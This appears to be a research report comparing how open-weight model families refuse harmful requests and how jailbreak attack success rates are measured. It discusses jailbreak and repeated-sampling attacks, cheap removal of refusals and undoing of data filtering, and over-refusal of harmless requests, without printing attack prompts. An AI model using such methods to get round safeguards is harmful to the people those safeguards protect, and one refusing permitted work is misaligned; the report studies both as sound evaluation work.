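Mistral's ban on malware appears in the version of its usage policy dated June 2026, which ConductAtlas' *mistral ai usage policy* quotes, but not in the November 2025 version. None of these bans settles the hard cases in security, where defenders may need the same code as attackers. Two companies with nearly identical rules could therefore train their models to respond differently.

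Less evidence is available for DeepSeek and Alibaba. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* classified 16 policies from nine developers line by line, but left out Alibaba's because it was too general. It found that DeepSeek's licence for an early open model banned child sexual abuse content but dealt in detail with only 5 of 17 kinds of harmful content. DeepSeek's rules for its hosted service covered nearly all of them. The study warns that the number of risks a company lists does not indicate how much work it does to reduce them.

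Many of these rules don't apply to downloaded models. Mistral excludes its open models from its usage policy. Google released Gemma 4 under a standard open-source licence so that developers would not have to deal with "prescriptive terms of service" (Google, *Gemma 4*, 2026). The older restrictions still bind users of earlier Gemma versions (Google, *Gemma Terms of Use*, 2026). Anyone who uses Gemma 4 through Google's service must also follow a prohibited use policy, according to a reply to Dawid_M in *GEMMA API. Important question*.

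### Why use rules are a poor guide to refusals

Meta applied the same use policy to Llama 2 and Llama 3, but Llama 3 complied with more unsafe requests. In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) sent 440 potentially unsafe instructions to 56 models. Llama 2 70B carried out 12% of them and Llama 3 70B carried out 35%. Google dropped its use restrictions with Gemma 4, but in *TukaBench* Gemma 4 31B complied with fewer harmful English requests than Gemma 3 27B.

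A company may forbid people to practise medicine through its model without a licence and still want the model to answer medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) put open-ended medical questions to four closed models in nine languages. Google's Gemini-3-Flash refused none of them, and no other model refused more than 0.44%.

A document on what the model itself should do would be a better guide. OpenAI published one, its Model Spec, in May 2024. It allowed discussion of adult topics but not erotica. Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4o, released that month, answered most requests for advice on adult topics, while most earlier OpenAI models had rejected them. GPT-4o still refused every request to write sexually explicit content. This is good evidence that a policy can change a model's refusal score while the developer's effort stays the same.

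### When a tester and a developer disagree

Every benchmark reflects someone's view of what a model should refuse. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) tested how models handle harmful text in otherwise harmless tasks, using ten categories of content that OpenAI restricts. It applied these categories to Llama, Gemma and Qwen as well, although their developers may not want the same restrictions.

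Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) took more care over this in *Beyond Binary Labels*. Their benchmark, DiagSafe, draws on public rules from several countries and gives the judge separate written criteria for each prompt. But a developer might still reject some of the choices in those criteria. For example, one prompt asks about a gas that some people inhale for pleasure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro described the pleasant effects without giving production steps, and the judge marked the answer unsafe because it contained too little warning. Kimi K2.6 also described the effects but emphasised nerve damage, and its answer passed, although a developer could reasonably allow both answers.

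Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose a tester sends 200 prompts to two models. Developer A wants its model to refuse all of them. Developer B permits 40, a fifth of the total, because it allows adult fiction and some security research. The models are equally robust, in that each wrongly answers 10% of the requests its developer wants refused. Model B also answers everything its developer permits. Then

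ASR of model A = (10% × 200) / 200 = 10%

ASR of model B = (10% × 160 + 40) / 200 = 28%.

Model B's ASR is nearly three times as high, although it is no easier to jailbreak. More generally, if s is the share of prompts that only developer B permits, and f is the failure rate on requests that each developer wants refused,

difference in ASR = s × (1 − f).

The difference is at most s, and it shrinks as attacks get stronger. If the attacks succeeded 80% of the time, model A's ASR would be 80% and model B's would be 84%. Policy therefore matters most in tests that use plain requests or weak attacks.

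### Results by type of harm

If policy explained most of the gaps between models, those gaps should nearly disappear on harms that every developer forbids. Broad averages show some sign of this. The models in *SORRY-Bench* carried out, on average, only 9–11% of instructions about harassment, child-related crimes and sexual crimes, but most of them readily gave legal advice. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 16 newer models, which declined about 95% of requests about violent crime but only 47% of those for specialised advice.

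Averages over many models can hide large differences between families, though. The AIR-Bench benchmark, which Stanford researchers run, groups its prompts into four kinds of risk. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) gives these scores, where 1 is the safest:

| Kind of risk | Llama 4 Maverick | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3 235B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System and operational | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
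| Content safety | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Societal | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| Legal and rights | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.88 |

DeepSeek R1 was 27 to 35 points behind Qwen3 in all four groups. A few disagreements about policy would probably have produced a more uneven pattern. But the groups are very broad, and "content safety" combines child abuse with adult sexual content, so this is fairly weak evidence.

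DiagSafe separates those two subjects. Li and colleagues ran downloaded models without filters or a system prompt, so the results reflect the models' own training. These are the shares of responses that the judge marked unsafe:

| Model | Explicit sexual content | Child sexual content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 7.6% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9.9% | 3.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.2% | 14.6% |
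| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 34.9% | 21.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 42.7% | 15.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.3% | 26.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.8% | 28.3% |

Gemma 4 did 13.5 points worse than DeepSeek-V4-Pro on explicit content, but the two scored almost the same on child sexual content, as we would expect if Google had chosen to allow more adult material than DeepSeek.

The difference between Llama and Qwen is harder to explain in this way. The gap between Llama 3.3's and Qwen3.6's unsafe rates fell from 46 points for explicit content to 24 for child sexual content, mostly because all the models did better on the latter. Llama's rate was still six times Qwen's, compared with seven times for explicit content. Meta bans child sexual content outright, so Llama's 28% unsafe rate is a failure by Meta's own standards.

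DiagSafe comes from the Chinese company Tencent, which makes competing models and used one of them as the judge. The judge agreed with human labels on 95% of a sample of 236 responses, so differences this large are unlikely to be judging errors. DiagSafe also found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax-M3 had overall unsafe rates within about two percentage points of each other, but their rates on radiological and nuclear weapons ranged from 11.6% to 26.0%. Policy can't easily explain that range either, because no developer is likely to want its model to help with those weapons.

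### Over-refusal

Refusing raises a model's score on a harm benchmark, even if the model refuses far too much. XSTest, a 2023 test set, was an early attempt to measure excessive refusal. It includes harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, and Llama 2 became the best-known example of a model that refused many of them. Mistral's example about stopping a Linux process showed the same problem.

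Meta's later models were less strict. Some of the rise from 12% to 35% in *SORRY-Bench* may be a loss of safety, since many of the instructions were plainly harmful. But Xie and colleagues suggest that such changes may reflect developers' shifting values and priorities. Teaching a model to distinguish stopping a program from hurting a person also takes more careful work than teaching it to refuse both. A developer could therefore put more effort into a model and get a worse score on harmful requests.

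XSTest, which tests for over-refusal, no longer separates the leading models. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025), Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.97 out of 1 on it and DeepSeek R1 scored 0.95. But over-refusal persists, as Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused nearly half of the harmless English requests in *TukaBench*. XSTest has been public since 2023, so developers have had time to train their models on similar questions, while *TukaBench* uses newer ones.

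Of the four models compared earlier using *aiXamine* results, Qwen3.5-27B resisted jailbreaks best but was also the most likely to refuse harmless requests. Its resistance may therefore come partly from a stricter policy or from training that made it too cautious.

DiagSafe suggests that strictness only partly explains Qwen's results. The judge also rated how useful each response was, from 0 to 3, with 1 for a bare refusal. Qwen3.6-27B averaged above 2 in each broad category, often with low unsafe rates, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had low unsafe rates but mostly scored below 1.5. Llama 3.1 8B did badly on both measures. For the inhaled gas prompt, Qwen declined, warned about the health risks and suggested making a dessert instead, whereas gpt-oss gave a brief refusal. Both responses count as failed attacks in an ASR, though Qwen's probably took more training to produce. The prompts were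 harmful, so the scores don't show how Qwen3.6 treats harmless ones.

### Political answers in Chinese models

Chinese developers also have to control what their models say about politics. According to *AI Risk Categorization Decoded*, a Chinese standard lists 31 safety risks that companies offering AI services in China must reduce. DeepSeek and Baidu, another Chinese company, were the only developers in that study with rules against disrupting social order, a category that includes subverting state authority.

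CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did, as NIST reported. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* gives results from a larger set of questions, on which Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored about the same as Kimi in Chinese. It was the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested, so it was more censored than Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B, which was in the same comparison.

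These scores measure agreement with official positions, not refusal. The difference between languages might come partly from the training text, because Chinese-language sources are censored. But Chinese rules require companies to test their services for political content, so at least some of the result is probably deliberate. That work takes staff and computing power, but jailbreak tests don't measure it. DeepSeek's high ASRs may therefore reflect where it directed its work, as well as how much it did. CAISI's results can't show how much of that work was political.

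### How much of the gap policy could explain

The *SORRY-Bench* results allow a rough upper limit. Mistral 7B carried out 67% of the instructions and Google's Gemma 7B carried out 18%, a gap of 49 points. Five of the benchmark's 44 categories concern advice from an unqualified source, and two concern adult content. Each category has ten instructions, so even if Mistral's model answered all 70 and Gemma refused all 70, they would account for only

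70 / 440 ≈ 16 points.

The other 33 points must come from subjects such as fraud, where Mistral's models also complied more than half the time. Someone would have to add many more categories to the contested list to explain the whole gap.

Policy explains even less of the gap between Mistral Large 2 and Gemma-3-1B in Cisco's conversations. If the two were equally robust, the formula above gives

s = (93% − 26%) / (100% − 26%) ≈ 90%.

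If Mistral's result only reflected what it wants its model to refuse, Mistral would have had to permit about nine-tenths of Cisco's harmful goals. Developers can't disagree that much about which subjects to refuse. Mistral's decision to leave most moderation to deployers could explain the result, but that is a choice about whether to train refusals at all.

Policy could explain far more of the 46-point gap between Large 4 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro in Mistral's own comparison, because all the requests were about cyberattacks, a contested subject. V4-Pro refused every direct request in FAR.AI's test, so DeepSeek may want its model to refuse openly malicious requests but help with ambiguous ones.

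### Separating policy from robustness

The simplest way to account for these differences would be to ask each developer, before the test, which prompts its model should refuse, and to count only failures on those. A developer could cheat by listing almost no prompts, so the tester would also need to publish each list. Testers could also report a separate score for harms that everyone condemns. *HarmProfile* (2026) has suitable categories for this, since it treats child sexual abuse material as a "zero-tolerance category" but notes that policy on adult content depends on context.

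Testers can also do this without the developers' help. They can send each request without a jailbreak first, keep only those that all the models refuse, and then try jailbreaks on that set. Since each model has already refused the requests, a policy of allowing them can't explain why it later complies. *ForesightSafety Bench* came close to this. Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Maverick both refused nearly all of its direct requests about everyday harms, so their policies on those requests can explain almost none of the gap that appeared between them under jailbreaks.

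This method is weaker when the jailbreak changes the request's apparent purpose. A developer may want its model to refuse a direct question about poisoning someone but to help with a murder scene in a novel. Testers could reduce this problem by giving every model the same written policy in a system prompt, including a rule on fiction. If a model still complied with requests that the policy clearly banned, differences in what developers consider harmful would not explain the result.

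## The view that refusal is a poor measure of effort in open-weight models

A developer could agree with a tester about which requests are harmful and still see little point in training an open-weight model to refuse them. Refusal takes little work to add, a model can learn some of it from text that other chatbots wrote, and anyone who downloads the weights can remove it. A sensible developer might therefore spend its safety budget on work that refusal tests don't measure. This argument is convincing for plain requests but weaker for jailbreaks, because training a model to resist them takes much more work.

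### How cheaply a model learns to refuse

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, measured how many safety examples a model needs before it starts refusing. They trained three base models, two from Meta's first Llama generation and one Falcon model, to follow instructions using 20,000 ordinary examples. They then repeated the training with between 100 and 2,000 safety examples added. They made the safety examples by rewriting hostile questions from a public Anthropic collection as instructions and having GPT-3.5 Turbo write safe replies, most of which were refusals.

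Without safety examples, the 7-billion-parameter Llama model gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Its responses became less harmful with only 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to make a large difference. Even 500 examples are a tiny part of the training set:

500 / 20,500 ≈ 2.4%.

The model didn't get noticeably worse at anything else. It scored 77.16% on a set of yes-or-no reading questions whether its training data included no safety examples or 1,000. Each training run needed only two graphics cards.

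Refusals that take this little training are also crude. After training on 2,000 safety examples, the model responded overcautiously to more than half of 50 harmless questions from XSTest. When the team wrote the safety examples as questions ("How do I...?"), the model still complied fairly often with the same kind of request phrased as an order ("Write a guide to..."). Bianchi and colleagues didn't test jailbreaks, and they expected expert attackers to find some that worked.

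The study came out in September 2023, the same month as Mistral 7B, and was co-written by Paul Röttger, who criticised that release. Mistral could have made its model refuse most plainly harmful requests at almost no cost, so the model's patchy refusals are better evidence of a choice or a lack of attention than of a small budget. Consistent refusal is equally weak evidence of high spending, because a model that refuses every plainly harmful request may have had a large safety team behind it, or only a few hundred examples and an afternoon of computing.

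### Refusals that the developer did not add

A model can also learn to refuse from data that nobody chose for safety. Bianchi and colleagues point out that models trained on ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, inherit some of ChatGPT's guardrails. In their tests, Guanaco, a model trained on public conversations from a volunteer project, gave unsafe responses to 24 of 50 malicious instructions, compared with 44 for their own model trained without safety examples.

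Some models refuse harmful requests even before instruction tuning. *base llms refuse too*, a LessWrong post, describes a test of three base models: Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 1 7B. The researchers sent each model 100 harmful requests and counted a response as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, and their chat versions refused 90%. Instruction tuning added about 42 percentage points, slightly less than half of the chat versions' refusal rate.

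The obvious explanation for refusals by base models, that web text now contains many of ChatGPT's answers, fits Qwen and Gemma fairly well but not Llama. The base versions of Qwen and Gemma often refused in the style of a chatbot, and chat training seemed to strengthen an internal mechanism that was already there. Meta trained the Llama model on text from before ChatGPT's release, but it still refused about half of the requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, and in some it said it didn't understand the request. One guess in the discussion under the post is that people write "Sorry, I can't help with that" very often online, with no chatbot involved.

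Other chatbots' answers probably explain some but not all of these base-model refusals, and some may come from the developer's own work. Commenters noted that Alibaba trained the base version of Qwen2 partly on text written by earlier Qwen models, and that Google said it had filtered unsafe material out of Gemma 2's training text. Subtracting the base model's refusal rate from the chat model's could therefore underestimate what the developer added.

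The refusal rate also depends heavily on the tester's prompt. Pythia, a research model with public training data, refused 13% of harmful requests in a simple question-and-answer format, but all of them when the prompt began by describing a helpful and polite assistant. A gap of ten or twenty points between two developers on plain requests could easily come from their training text or the tester's prompt. Nobody in the discussion tested whether refusals inherited from training text hold up under jailbreaks, so we can't infer much from these results about the gaps that jailbreaks reveal.

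### Why a refusal score says little about a downloaded model

OpenAI's work on gpt-oss shows that a refusal score is worth little when people can cheaply remove the refusals, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says they can with open-weight models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) produced a version of the larger gpt-oss model that refused almost nothing, without reducing its general ability. They then trained that version further on biology. The released model scored zero on one set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, while the further-trained version beat the human experts' score. A refusal test on those questions would have given the released model a perfect score without measuring what it could do once its refusals were removed.

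An attacker may not have to do this work. Wallace and colleagues note that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models.

If refusals are this easy to remove, a developer could reasonably put its effort elsewhere. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) rates the available methods and counts training data curation among the most important, along with audits in which testers can alter the model as an attacker would. Neither would necessarily raise a model's refusal rate.

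### Filtering the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model stays ignorant of dangerous material that its developer has removed from the training text. The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without material related to biological threats. To filter the text, a program searched every document for words on a blocklist. In one version, the team dropped every document with at least two of those words, about 8% of the total. In another, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in part of the data, and the team kept the ones it judged harmless.

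The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than chance on the hardest version of the biology test. Most of this ignorance remained after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, which is more than ten times as much training as the best earlier safeguards had withstood.

Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that training did. The whole run took about a day and a half on 80 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours. At $4 an hour, that comes to

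2,880 × $4 ≈ $11,500.

Filtering thirty times as much text would cost around $350,000 if the cost grew in proportion. That is a lot more than a few hundred safety examples cost, but not much for a company that trains large models. Deciding what to remove, which takes expert time, is probably harder.

AISI returned to the question in October 2026. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences instead of text, with and without proteins from viruses. Removing viral proteins from the training data hurt the models' performance on those proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged.

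Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. Unfiltered models got much better at predicting what mutations do as they grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtered models gained 99% as much for non-viral proteins but only 36% as much for viral ones, though the uncertainty in the viral figure is wide (13% to 60%).

But the filtered models regained the lost ability when the team trained them on the missing proteins, which took less than $80 of computing even for the largest model. AISI calls filtering effective and selective, "but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, from Scale Labs, also found that biological models could sometimes recover excluded knowledge quickly.

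Maiwald and colleagues also calculated the cost of undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. One training run would take about ten hours on a chip that rents for $5 an hour, or $50. The two papers agree on the amount of training needed and differ mainly in how they describe it. Ten thousand steps is far more than it takes to undo other safeguards, but it costs very little.

The estimate assumes the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues think getting that text may be the real obstacle, because the research collection they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Protein sequences are mostly public, so filtering probably protects a protein model less than it protects a language model.

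How thoroughly a developer filters training data matters a lot. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, it reused an existing filter for weapons-related text and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. To test the effect, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. The two did about equally well on biology. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, reports more success in removing material about weapons. The filtered model's accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell by 33% relative to a random-guessing baseline, and the model kept its useful abilities.

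Filtering can't replace refusal training for every kind of harm, though. A model needs precise facts to help with a biological weapon, but hardly any special knowledge to write a hateful message. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which researchers trained models on data with toxic text filtered out, then gave them ordinary safety training. These models were sometimes less resistant to attacks than models that had seen the toxic text, perhaps because a model has to recognise harmful behaviour to avoid it. A developer could therefore do extra work on its data and get a worse attack success rate (ASR).

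Outsiders can't easily give developers credit for filtering training data. Google, Meta and OpenAI have all mentioned filtering, but O'Brien and colleagues found that no frontier developer had published precise details of what it removed, how much it removed, or how well the filtering worked.

### Testing the worst case before release

OpenAI ran experiments on gpt-oss to help decide whether to release it. Most developers of open-weight models had tested how often the finished model refused. Wallace and colleagues, who ran the experiments, call this a flaw because a determined attacker will modify the model. They used OpenAI's own training methods to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars.

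OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that even the altered version of gpt-oss did not reach the company's "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can meaningfully help novices create known threats. The altered version also did worse overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the "High" level too.

Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2. On most of the biology tests, at least one of those models was already about as capable as the released gpt-oss, so OpenAI concluded that the release would add little new risk. The comparison isn't quite fair, since OpenAI gave only its own model the extra training. The other models' worst-case capability was probably higher than the tests showed.

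This kind of test takes far more skill and computing power than adding refusals, but it doesn't count toward a developer's score on a jailbreak benchmark. However, testing protects people only if the developer would delay or change a release after a bad result, and OpenAI was judging its own model against its own threshold.

### Guard models

Several developers also publish guard models. *AprielGuard* (2025), from the software company ServiceNow, describes the main ones:

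| Developer | Guard model | Parameters | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | Text and images |
| Google | ShieldGemma | 9 billion (version tested) | Sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment |
| Alibaba | Qwen3Guard | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | Up to 119 languages and dialects |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 or 120 billion | Whatever the deployer's written policy covers |

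Qwen3Guard sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe, so deployers can choose whether to block controversial text. ServiceNow's comparison of guard models includes none from DeepSeek. It also lists Llama Guard and ShieldGemma as unable to detect jailbreaks, but Meta has a separate small model for that, and ServiceNow was promoting its own guard model.

Qwen3Guard is also evidence against what Cisco concluded from a technical report in which Alibaba did not discuss safety. Alibaba built these guard models in three sizes, and testing Qwen3-32B alone could not have revealed that work.

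Guard models are a problem for the case against measuring refusal, however. If a developer shouldn't bother with refusals because people can remove them, it should bother even less with a guard model, which an attacker can simply leave out. AISI says that people can trivially disable such external safeguards, but still considers them useful against accidental harm and unsophisticated misuse, and for deployers who want to build them into products. Refusals are also easy to remove and have the same uses.

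### What refusal tests can still show

The first reply to this view is that most people use models without altering them, which seems likely, although none of these studies measures how many do. A teenager using a homework app gets whatever refusals the developer and deployer left in place, even if a method exists for removing them. The reply is weaker for people who intend harm, since they can download a version that someone else has already altered.

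Critics of the view also point out that resisting attacks takes more effort than refusing plain requests, and that a model can refuse plain requests without resisting attacks, as DeepSeek V4 Pro does. Training on a few hundred examples of the kind Bianchi and colleagues used would be very unlikely to produce the fortyfold increase in attack time that AISI saw between two closed systems, though defences outside the model account for part of that increase. Such training probably wouldn't explain how well gpt-oss-20b resisted attacks in Cisco's conversations either, and that model had no outside defences.

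Even a cheap test can separate careless developers from careful ones, if one reads it correctly. Suppose that 95% of careful developers release models that refuse plain requests, and that 80% of careless ones do too. These numbers are invented. A model that passes the test is then

0.95 / 0.80 ≈ 1.2

times as likely to come from a careful developer as from a careless one, which is hardly any evidence. A model that fails is

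0.20 / 0.05 = 4

times as likely to come from a careless developer.

On a hard jailbreak test, by contrast, passing is strong evidence of care, but failing is only weak evidence of carelessness. If 40% of careful developers' models pass and only 5% of careless developers' models do, a careful developer's model is 8 times as likely to pass (0.40 / 0.05). A careless developer's model is only about 1.6 times as likely to fail (0.95 / 0.60), because most careful developers' models fail too.

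The results for the five families roughly fit this pattern. Mistral 7B's poor results on plain requests are stronger evidence about Mistral's priorities in 2023 than Llama's good results are about Meta's. If a model does badly only under a strong attack, that is fairly weak evidence about its developer. This reasoning assumes that careful developers rarely leave refusals out on purpose. If Mistral left them out because it wanted deployers to decide what to refuse, the factor of four would be too high.

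### Measurements that would track effort better

Testers could make refusal scores more informative by always reporting over-refusal rates alongside them. A model that resists adaptive attacks and still answers similar-looking harmless requests is better evidence of effort than one that only has a low attack success rate, because doing both takes more careful work.

A tester could detect filtering by removing a model's refusals and comparing its knowledge of dangerous subjects with that of equally capable models. Wallace and colleagues did this with gpt-oss and o4-mini. If a Gemma model knew much less about biological threats than a Qwen model that matched it on everything else, Google had probably filtered its training data more thoroughly. Both models would need the same extra training before the test, or the one easier to train would look more dangerous.

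The tester could then measure how much computing power and data it takes to restore the missing knowledge, as Maiwald and colleagues did for proteins. A cost in dollars would be easier to compare across developers than a refusal rate, provided every tester used the same method and data.

These measurements would still show results more than effort. OpenAI halved some of its biology data with no visible effect, so a tester would have concluded that it had done nothing. To find out how much work a developer did, outsiders would need its records of how many people worked on safety, what the team removed from the training text, how much computing power it spent on worst-case tests, and what result would have stopped the release.

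## Whether attack success rates can be compared across models

Two equally safe models can have very different attack success rates (ASRs) if a tester attacks one more often, judges its responses more strictly, or runs the two with different settings. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) sets out when a comparison between two ASRs is fair and argues that many published comparisons are not. By its conditions, most of the gaps between the five families are too small or too poorly documented to support a ranking, but a few of the largest do support one.

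### What an ASR estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft compare jailbreak tests with medical trials. If 65% of patients on a new drug survive for three years, against 40% on the old one, researchers use those figures to estimate how future patients would do. Similarly, an attack success rate (ASR) from 100 prompts is an estimate of how likely a certain kind of attack is to succeed in general.

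The likelihood that an attack succeeds depends on the harmful goals, the attack procedure, the number of attempts and the definition of success, which a judge applies imperfectly. Two attack success rates (ASRs) are comparable only if they estimate the same thing, which the paper calls conceptual coherence. Comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another fails this condition. Each ASR must also measure its quantity accurately, which the paper calls measurement validity. Giving every model the same test doesn't guarantee accuracy, just as an intelligence test in English doesn't compare children fairly if only some speak English.

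ASR can be misleading when the prompts aren't clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier jailbreak study. Without any jailbreak, models had complied with 31% to 52% of them. One prompt asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, one clearly broke OpenAI's rules, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. The earlier study had reported an ASR of over 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this category, probably more because of the prompts than the models.

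### The number of attempts

The paper's main example is a study by Huang and colleagues, who reported that their jailbreak method had an ASR of 89% against Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for an older method. But they drew 392 responses to each prompt with their own method and used the most promising one, while the older method got a single response. If an attack succeeds with probability p on each independent try, it succeeds at least once in K tries with probability

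1 − (1 − p)^K.

For an attack that works 1% of the time, this gives 9.6% after 10 tries and 39.5% after 50. After 392 tries it is

1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 98%.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested how often repeated sampling alone would succeed. They sent the 160 prompts to Llama 2 7B without a jailbreak, drew 50 responses to each with increased output randomness, and counted a prompt as a success if any response complied. The attack success rate was 83%. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in the earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, with a slightly different judge.

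Giving both models the same number of tries makes the comparison fairer, but the ranking can still depend on what that number is. Suppose model A always gives in on 10% of the goals and never on the rest, while model B gives in 10% of the time on every goal. With one try per goal, both have an ASR of 10%. With ten tries, A's is still 10%, but B's is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%.

Neither figure is wrong. The first describes someone who tries once and gives up, and the second describes someone persistent.

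Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and these errors are independent, a model that never produces a harmful response will have an ASR of 98% after 392 tries.

### How judge error creates a gap

A judge can miss harmful responses and can flag harmless ones. The ASR it produces is, on average,

ASR = (share of harmful responses it catches × true rate) + (share of harmless responses it flags × (1 − true rate)).

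Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that both respond harmfully half the time. Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* spells out the numbers. For the first model, the judge catches 76% of the harmful responses and flags 16% of the harmless ones. For the second, whose style looks more suspicious to it, it catches 90% and flags 30%:

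ASR of model 1 = 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 46%

ASR of model 2 = 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 60%.

The judge is right 80% of the time on both models, and yet they end up 14 points apart.

A judge's errors can move a model's measured attack success rate away from the true rate by at most the share of responses it gets wrong. Apart from chance, the measured gap between two equally safe models therefore can't exceed the sum of the judge's error rates on the two models. A judge that is wrong 20% of the time on each model could create a gap of up to 40 points, and one that is wrong 5% of the time could create a gap of up to 10.

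### Evidence on judge error

*MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of 10,389 scripted attack conversations, shows how much the choice of judge can matter. It reports attack success rates for three small models, with one try per conversation. The DeepSeek model is another small Qwen model trained on R1's output.

| Judge | DeepSeek-R1 7B | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard | 83.3% | 81.1% | 68.2% |
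| Qwen3Guard | 73.5% | 75.2% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.6% | 48.0% | 63.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 43.9% | 42.9% | 48.8% |

Llama is the safest of the three according to the first two judges and the least safe according to the other two.

People also labelled a sample of the responses. Llama Guard's labels matched theirs on 77% of DeepSeek's responses, 79% of Qwen's and 93% of Llama's. The labels from the GPT judge, which the paper calls GPT-4o-mini in one place and GPT-4.1-mini in another, matched on only 13%, 14% and 46% respectively, mostly because it labelled harmful responses as safe. The DeepSeek and Qwen models write out their reasoning before they answer, which may have made their responses harder for the GPT judge to classify.

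Llama Guard is clearly the better of these two judges, but its ranking is also unreliable. Its error rates on DeepSeek and Llama total about 30 points, twice the gap it found between the two models. It also flagged more than half of the harmless responses from DeepSeek and Qwen, compared with 2% of Llama's. That comparison is uncertain, though, because the figures for Qwen are consistent with a sample of only nine harmless responses.

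*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports even worse results. An automatic judge had flagged 6,642 responses from two Gemma models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-32B as harmful, but people rated only 1,437 of them harmful. On a balanced selection of these responses, four other judges did little better than chance, and their accuracy depended on which model had written the response. On requests sent without a jailbreak, one judge classified 45% of Llama's responses correctly and 58% of the larger Gemma's. But the study left out every response that the first judge considered safe, and most of those were probably easy to classify, so judges should do much better than chance on a full set of responses.

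Other checks are more reassuring. In *Multitask Mayhem* (2024), a GPT-4o judge matched human labels on 92% to 97% of the responses from each of three models, including Llama 3.1 8B. The judge only had to decide whether the model had answered or rejected the request, which is easier than deciding whether an answer is harmful. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that three judges all rated Llama 3 8B safer than Qwen3-8B, with ASRs of 12% to 16% for Llama and 17% to 22% for Qwen.

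A judge that is accurate in one study may not be accurate in another. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 93% of 200 responses, and it missed harm in 13 of its 14 errors. In *MultiBreak*, a judge that may be the same one agreed with people on 13% of DeepSeek's responses. To compare models, a tester therefore has to check the judge on each model separately, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend.

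### Settings that change a score

A tester's settings can change a model's attack success rate even when the developer has changed nothing. For example, turning on reasoning halved Grok 4.1 Fast's rate in Cisco's test conversations.

The clearest measurement of a system prompt's effect comes from Pythia, a research model whose refusals rose from 13% to 100% when the prompt described a polite assistant. There is less evidence for the five families, since Mistral reported no result without its safety prompt. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) used a safety prompt while training a small reasoning model and removed it for the final test, because users of an open model may not add one. Other settings changed at the same time, so the results don't isolate the effect of the prompt.

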